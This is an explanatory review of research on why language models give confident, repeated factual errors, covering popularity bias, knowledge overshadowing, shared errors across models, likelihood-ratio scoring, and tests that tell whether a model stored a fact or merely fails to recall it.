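A model that learns from what people write will also learn their misconceptions. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) gives the example of the fruit that Adam and Eve ate, which people often say was an apple, though the Bible doesn't specify. Goel had models choose from listed answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which covers many such beliefs. The answer the model rated most likely was correct 42% of the time with the smallest version of GPT-2 and 36% with the largest, as one would expect if larger models learn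 misconceptions better. The LLaMA-2 models showed no clear trend. TruthfulQA consists of questions written to provoke this kind of mistake, so it can't show how many repeated errors on ordinary questions have this cause.

**Better-known names and frequent pairings.** In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. About 40–70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right one, and 20–40% appeared alongside the subject of the question more often than the right one did. For example, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director.

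The first range isn't strong evidence by itself, since about half of randomly chosen wrong answers might also be more popular. The medians for ChatGPT are more revealing:

| Question | Right answer | ChatGPT's wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film director | 21 | 5 |
| Song performer | 31.5 | 39 |
| Player's birthplace | 75 | 186 |

When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, it typically named a much better-known city than the right one, and it named the same few cities again and again. But the wrong directors it gave were typically more obscure than the right ones, so popularity can't explain most of those errors.

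Ni and colleagues also found that the models were often more confident in a wrong answer when it frequently appears alongside the subject. They saw this pattern for films and songs but mostly not for birthplaces, and it was no weaker in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model than in a 7-billion-parameter one.

The best evidence of cause and effect comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They trained models from scratch on artificial data with no false statements. The data contained pairs of statements that shared most of their tokens but ended differently, with one ending 2 to 100 times as common as the other. The models often gave the common ending where the rare one was correct. The rate of this error rose with the logarithm of the ratio, so each doubling added about the same amount.

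The rate also rose with model size and with the length of the shared text relative to the text that distinguishes the two statements. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" rules out politicians, and a model completed the sentence with Kim Jong Un. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as p(y|A, B) being roughly p(y|A), meaning that the model answers as if condition B were missing. The Volvo B58 question may be an example, because BMW would be a good answer if the question didn't mention Volvo. To check for this, one can delete a condition and ask again. If the answer should change but doesn't, the model is probably ignoring that condition.

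In Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison, preference training raised the share of the top answer, and it does this for wrong answers too. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) studied errors on questions that a model had answered correctly under a different prompt. About 20% of these errors began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. Of the three filters tested, the one based on sampling missed the most errors. Base models also made high-certainty errors, so later training seems to make models more certain of many of these errors without being the only source of them.

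Thinking before answering can concentrate errors even when the weights stay the same. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched thinking on and off in two Qwen3 models and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If four wrong samples split three to one, C is 6/12, or 0.5. C was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, it rose from 0.60 to 0.75. The rise remained when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice with thinking on and at least twice with it off. Thinking also reduced the number of errors, so voting remained about as useful overall. The tests covered mathematics,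 science and multiple-choice questions, and nobody seems to have repeated them on open recall.

### Asking in different words

If an error depends on the prompt, changing the prompt may expose it. Simhi and colleagues tested this in *HACK* by changing only the text around a question. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then added, for example, an instruction to be accurate or a chatty introduction. The models then got 3–14% of these questions wrong. After an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The new prompts also had one worked example instead of three, which may account for some of the errors.

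Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9–43% of these errors were high-certainty. To see whether the same errors came back under other prompts, the researchers compared the sets of errors from two prompts, dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in either. For all errors, the result was 0.29–0.47. If the sets are of similar size, about 45–64% of the errors under one prompt also occurred under the other.

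High-certainty errors recurred under a second prompt more often than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, roughly 40–60% of them were high-certainty errors again, compared with about 10–25% for equally large random selections of errors. Changing the prompt would therefore have exposed about half of these high-certainty errors. It might expose fewer on questions that the model never answers correctly, which the researchers left out.

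Errors were similarly persistent in Ding's data. The students wrote their own prompts. On 50% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one student, and on 28% it was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question. So more than half of the questions that led to a confident error did so under every prompt. This proportion somewhat overstates persistence, because only two or three students tried a typical question.

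In the made-up example with 100 questions, large samples leave 70 unanimous answers, of which 60 are right. Suppose rewording the question changes half of the ten wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The check then flags eight answers, five of them wrong, and 57 of the remaining 62 are right. Accuracy rises from 86% among all the unanimous answers to 92% among those that pass, but five of these are still wrong.

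Some models also repeat their mistakes more than others. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested models on known medical mistakes by presenting the same clinical situation in different forms. Models that applied medical concepts more consistently repeated the mistakes more often than other models with similar medical knowledge. But within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict where the mistakes would be, so a model's general consistency is little help in deciding which of its answers to doubt.

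The new wording shouldn't introduce candidate answers the way the bank-account sentence did in the Mount Bartle Frere test. If adding a sentence like that changes the model's answer, we learn more about the added sentence than about the original answer.

### Asking a different model

Different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Llama wouldn't necessarily have exposed the other 90.4% of these errors. It may have given the same wrong answer in most samples but not all, and Tan and colleagues don't report how often it was right.

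They used this difference between models to build a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on the verifier predicts whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines this prediction with that of a probe on the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

The researchers chose λ, between 0 and 1, using separate validation questions. For Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on TriviaQA, adding Qwen2.5 14B as the verifier raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.85. When the probes had been trained on SciQ instead, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.80. For probes trained and tested on the same dataset, the gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 across all eight combinations of model and dataset.

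They also compared verifiers for Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ. The first model's probe scored 0.825 by itself.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

The small verifiers were slightly worse than the first model's own probe, but combining the two helped, which suggests that they detect partly different errors. With the large verifiers, nearly all the gain came from the verifier, and with Qwen2.5 72B the best setting used only the verifier. A large open model could therefore check answers from a commercial model whose hidden states are unavailable, given enough graded answers to train the probe. The verifier processes each answer once, so this takes much less compute than drawing another ten or twenty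 samples.

### Errors that models share

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems, because their errors are not independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

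Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

These rates can't be compared directly with the much lower 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. If a second model corrects 70% of the first model's errors and repeats 60% of the rest, it repeats 18% of the first model's errors overall. Requiring the second model to give the same answer every time would lower the figure further. Multiple-choice questions also make agreement more likely, since models that can't answer correctly may all pick the same plausible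 wrong option.

Models' errors may overlap less when they answer without options. In *HACK*, the three models answered this way, and the errors of each pair on questions both could answer overlapped by only 0.09–0.16, using the same measure as for different prompts.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make a vote less accurate. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote also included weaker models, which may partly explain why it did worse than the best model.

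Models from different companies can also make the same confident errors. Ding found 14 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. The sample is small, and a few of the reference answers may be wrong.

Models can agree on an answer even when there is no fact to know. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts and then answer one another's questions. The models chose the intended answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The figure was 86% when the model that wrote the question had first written a paragraph about the concept, which the answering model never saw. Hints in the options, such as the intended one being the longest, explain only part of this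 agreement.

It may help to choose models that write differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their replies to the same open-ended prompts. If two replies take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they share many patterns. The researchers corrected for length and character frequency by repeating the calculation on scrambled replies.

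Pairs of models with less similar replies shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested, though the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen for less similar replies gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. Choosing models whose replies differed in meaning had no such benefit when the first measure of similarity was held fixed.

### Scoring how much the question raises an answer's probability

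A common name can have a high likelihood partly because it is likely after almost any question. Goel therefore divides an answer's likelihood by its probability after a bare question mark, and calls answers with a high ratio "surprisingly likely":

τ(a, q) = P(a|q) / P(a|"?")

The idea comes from methods of paying people for honest reports, which reward answers that are more common than expected. Holtzman and colleagues used nearly the same calculation to correct for rare wordings.

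Goel's example is a question about which Dutch city has the government's headquarters. Suppose a model gives Amsterdam a probability of 0.60 and The Hague, the right answer, 0.30. After only a question mark, the probabilities are 0.010 and 0.001. Dividing each answer's first probability by its second gives Amsterdam a score of 60 and The Hague a score of 300, so The Hague now ranks first.

On TruthfulQA, choosing the listed answer with the highest ratio was more accurate than choosing the one with the highest likelihood:

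| Base model | Highest likelihood | Highest length-normalised likelihood | Highest ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

For the LLaMA-2 models, normalising by length alone gave most of the improvement. A long answer has a low probability both after the question and after the bare question mark, so the ratio also removes much of the penalty for length. Only the remaining 4 to 7 points are likely to come from correcting for familiar answers. For GPT-2 XL, normalising by length made no difference, so correcting for familiar answers seems to matter more for that model.

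The ratio also introduced errors. With LLaMA-2 7B, it corrected 313 answers but made 120 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose from 4% to 74% on questions that mix up two people, but fell from 75% to 8% in the misinformation category. In many of the categories that got worse, the right answer was "I have no comment", and asking the question does little to make that response more likely. Goel suggests requiring a minimum likelihood or ratio before accepting an answer.

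A list of sampled answers would also need a minimum likelihood, because the ratio can favour obscure names. A small Dutch town with a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.000001 after the question mark alone would score 1,000 and rank above The Hague.

The method is least useful when the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time. If a wrong answer has a likelihood of 0.99 and the right one 0.001, the right answer wins only if it is more than 990 times less likely than the wrong one after the bare question mark. The right answer also has to be among the candidates. Goel's models chose among answers that the benchmark supplied, but when every sample gives the same wrong answer, beam search or a second model would first have to supply alternatives.

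## When the model holds the right answer but does not produce it

A list of sampled answers shows what a model produces in response to one wording of a question. A different prompt about the same fact can produce an answer that ranked low on the list or never appeared on it. Using a probe, Gekhman and colleagues found signs that a model can hold a correct answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples, but a probe needs access to the model's hidden states.

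*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts, so its method also works on commercial models. The title refers to two reasons for a wrong answer. Either the model never stored the fact in training (an empty shelf), or it stored the fact but the question fails to bring it out (a lost key).

### Separate tests for storage and recall

Each fact in the study links two entities from a Wikipedia passage. One passage describes how the band Love and Money was formed by three former members of the group Friends Again and bassist Bobby Paterson. A direct question asks for the entity that comes later in the passage, in this case the bassist. A reversed question gives the bassist and asks for the band.

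Calderon and colleagues wrote ten questions for each fact:

- two tests of storage, which show the model the passage up to just before the answer and have it either continue the text or answer a question
- four questions without the passage, two direct and two reversed, each pair with one wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday language
- multiple-choice versions of those four, with four options each

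They drew eight answers to each question at temperature 1 and calculated the share that was correct:

g(q) = c / (c + i)

Here c is the number of correct answers and i is the number of incorrect ones. The formula leaves out refusals and partly correct answers, which made up less than 5% of the replies. With three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four refusals, g(q) is 0.75, although only three of the eight replies were correct.

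A model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5, which is a stricter standard than winning a vote. On the Suez list, 1869 comes first with a 33% share, but the model would still fail the question. A model "encodes" a fact if it passes at least one of the two storage tests with thinking turned off. It "knows" the fact only if it passes all four questions without the passage.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and wrote the questions. It was instructed to reject answers that were easy to guess, such as "South Africa" after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg. It also used web search to remove questions with several possible answers. After a manual check, 2,150 facts remained. The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking and collected about 4.5 million answers.

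### Most of the facts were stored

These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of all the facts:

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | Encoded, but not known even with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
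| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they could not recall 26–34% of the facts (the paper's introduction gives 25–33%). In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models encode more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. Their Gemma results only partly support this. From the 1-billion- to the 27-billion-parameter model, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but not recalled grew. But the larger model had encoded many more facts that it could fail to recall, and its direct recall rose from about 6% to 47% of encoded facts.

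### Obscure facts and reversed questions

To study obscure facts, the researchers compared the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

The encoding gap looks small partly because both figures are close to 100%, but obscure facts were about 11 times as likely as popular ones to be missing. Gemini had still encoded about six in seven of the obscure facts it didn't know directly. Thinking raised recall by 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

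Reversed questions were harder for nearly every model. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reversed questions for 74%. On the direct questions alone, it failed on about 17% of encoded facts, roughly half its failure rate on the stricter four-question test. With thinking, the gap between direct and reversed questions shrank from nine percentage points to two.

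When the same questions came with four answer options, reversed questions were no longer harder than direct ones. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both kinds. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the link in both directions but couldn't always recall it in reverse.

Another possible explanation is that once "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model can go from the band to the bassist, the direction it saw in training. Multiple choice therefore shows that the model has stored the fact, but not necessarily in both directions. Under either explanation, a model may recognise an answer that it can't produce.

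### How much of the gap comes from the tests?

*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), a blog post about the study, points out that a lenient test for storage and a strict one for recall will produce a gap even if the model does equally well on both kinds of question. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly each time, with or without the passage. It would pass 81% of questions, where a pass means getting at least five of eight samples right. It would count as encoding 96% of the facts, because that requires passing only one of two questions, but as knowing only 42%, because that requires passing all four.

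Results at a stricter threshold help to rule this out as the main explanation. Calderon and colleagues also tried 0.99, which requires every graded answer to be right. A model with a 70% chance of getting each answer right would encode only about 11% of the facts at this threshold, but the leading models still encoded nearly all of them. Given the passage, they must have answered correctly almost every time for most facts. The exact size of the gap still depends on how many questions a model has to pass.

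The storage tests could also count good guesses as stored facts. A passage of about 100 words contains many clues, and a capable model might infer the answer from them without having learned it. Turning thinking off and removing guessable answers reduces but can't eliminate this problem. The smallest Gemma model passed the storage test for only 14% of the facts, so the answers weren't obvious from the passages, but a larger model can guess better. Testing a model on passages about events after its training data ended would measure guessing directly.

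The tests can also miss stored facts, for example if a model learned a fact from a differently worded source. With thinking, the models correctly answered questions about 5–20% of the facts that had failed the storage tests (one of the paper's figures says 5–15%). The models may have inferred some of these answers and had already stored others.

All the facts come from Wikipedia, which models probably see often in training. The 95–98% figure is therefore weak evidence about facts that appear only in a local newspaper or a specialist database. When a model fails to produce one of those facts, it is more likely that the model does not hold it.

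### Why thinking helps with simple facts

It isn't obvious why thinking should help with a question such as who played bass in a band, which has no steps to work through. In the models trained to think, more questions had mostly correct samples when thinking was on. Thinking may make the answers more varied, which gives the right one more chances to appear, but this can't be the whole explanation. Greater variety would explain a rise from zero correct samples in eight to two, but not a rise to seven. In the Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, the right answer appeared at least once for more questions but consistently for fewer.

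In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by testing models with thinking turned on and off, drawing up to 100 samples per question in each mode. Thinking increased coverage for all three models on both sets of factual questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. So thinking can produce answers that are likely to be missed even in many samples drawn without it.

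Some of the benefit of thinking comes simply from the extra computation before the answer. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less. On SimpleQA Verified, the filler helped less beyond about 2,000 tokens, and no amount of it matched real thinking.

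The content of the thinking also matters. Gemini gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but when allowed to think, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. The list of the first nine kings was enough for Gemini to name the tenth. Across both datasets, such lists of facts improved coverage much more than filler of similar length.

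But a model can also invent facts while it thinks. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right in 71.1% of samples whose stated facts were all correct and in 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. Much of this difference arises because harder questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained among samples for the same question.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar benefit on TriviaQA, where thinking raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 45.2% to 60.1%. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised it by only another 1.1 points, and raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 0.7 points. That instruction is unlikely to recover many more answers from a model that already thinks by default.

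### Correct answers that the model fails to start

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Giving a random first token instead lowered accuracy in every model.

The first token is also a clue to the answer. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris without knowing it. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and gave each question both its own first token and its partner's. They matched the tokens so that the model gave the right and wrong starts about equal probability. The four models tested continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one for 60–67% of questions, against 50%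 by chance. This suggests some stored knowledge beyond the clue, although the effect is modest.

Finding the right start without help is much harder. When Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters, it produced a correct candidate for two-thirds of the questions. But it was usually more confident in the continuation of its own wrong start, so the search helped only about as much as beam search.

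Further training can also move a rare right answer to the top. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, to train models on questions answered without thinking. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. For some of the remaining questions, the right answer had not appeared in any of 128 samples taken before training. The trained models answered 6–13% of these correctly with greedy decoding. Voting among 32 samples from the original models brought only small gains.

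The original models rarely produced most of the answers that training brought to the top, but 256 samples usually included them. Training made no meaningful difference on SimpleQA, where the models started at only about 4–5% accuracy. Very low accuracy may therefore mean that the model lacks the facts, or that they are too hard to reach even with this kind of training.

### When to change the question

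More samples help when the top two answers are close or when new answers keep appearing. The Good–Turing estimate is a standard way to estimate the total probability of the answers not yet seen. It divides the number of answers that appeared exactly once by the number of samples. If three answers appeared exactly once in 100 samples, the next sample has about a 3% chance of giving a new answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that the last 200 of 1,000 samples added only 0.3% of the total probability for Mistral 7B's answers about who wrote a book.

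Once the shares are stable, changing the prompt is a better use of the next 100 requests:

| State of the list | What to try |
| --- | --- |
| The top two answers are close, or new ones keep appearing | Draw more samples with the same prompt |
| The shares are stable but no answer has a large share | Turn thinking on and make a new list |
| The answers are still scattered | Add related facts to the prompt |
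| A few candidates seem plausible | Offer them as options, or ask the reversed question about each |
| The fact is private or newer than the training data | Look it up |

Letting the model think before it answers is the remedy with the strongest evidence, although it takes more compute per sample. The answers it gives after thinking need a separate list. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, say it is still unclear how to tell when a model should think. It is reasonable to turn thinking on when the most common answer makes up a low share of the samples, but this will miss questions where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

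**Related facts.** The user can ask the model for facts about the subject in a separate request, check them, remove any that name a candidate as the answer, and put the rest before the original question. If statements naming a candidate are left in, the new list of answers will mostly measure how readily the model repeats the prompt.

A reversed question tests a candidate answer by giving it to the model and asking for the original subject. If the candidate is Bobby Paterson, the reversed question could be which band he formed with three former members of Friends Again. The question needs enough detail to have only one answer. For example, "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" is too vague, so Calderon and colleagues also name the director. Failing to name the original subject is only weak evidence against the candidate, because even GPT-5 failed the reversed questions for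 about a quarter of the facts it had encoded.

When a model judges candidate answers, the options should appear in a different order each time so that position bias doesn't decide the result. Calderon and colleagues always included the right answer among the options, but a list of sampled answers may omit it. Adding candidates from another model and a "none of these" option makes it less likely that the model will have to choose between wrong answers.

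The blog post recommends rewording the question first because doing so takes little effort. But Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference between Wikipedia's wording and everyday wording. Rewording is therefore more useful for checking a suspicious answer than for recovering facts.

### Telling recovered knowledge from a lucky guess

If the right answer appears in none of eight samples, then in two of eight after a change of prompt, the improvement may be luck, especially if there are few plausible answers. Seven of eight would be much stronger evidence that the new prompt brought out something the model had stored. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time on a single attempt, but gets at least five of eight right only 2.7% of the time.

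Trying many prompts increases the chance that one succeeds by luck. If each of ten prompts has a 10% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one will do so about 65% of the time. The successful prompt should therefore be retested with new samples, preferably on other questions of the same kind as well.

One way to test a clue that gives the first letter of the right answer is to replace it with the first letter of a wrong answer of the same type. If the model follows both clues equally readily and with equal confidence, the clue probably supplied the answer. When the prompt adds facts instead, a list of true but unrelated facts of the same length shows how much of the improvement comes from the longer prompt alone.

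The chance that a recovered answer reflects stored knowledge also depends on the model. About 96% of the facts that GPT-5 knew only with thinking had passed the storage tests, compared with 86% for GPT-5-mini and only about half for the smallest Gemma model. The storage tests' errors affect these figures, but the figures still suggest more caution about answers recovered from small models.

All these comparisons require a known right answer. Without one, a stable new answer shows only that the model tends to give it under the new prompt, and a widespread misconception could pass the direct, reversed and multiple-choice tests. In that case, the facts in the model's thinking are worth checking separately. When Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues simulated keeping only samples whose thinking contained facts and no detected errors, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9%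 to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. They used web search to check the facts, so someone with the same tools could often look up the answer directly.
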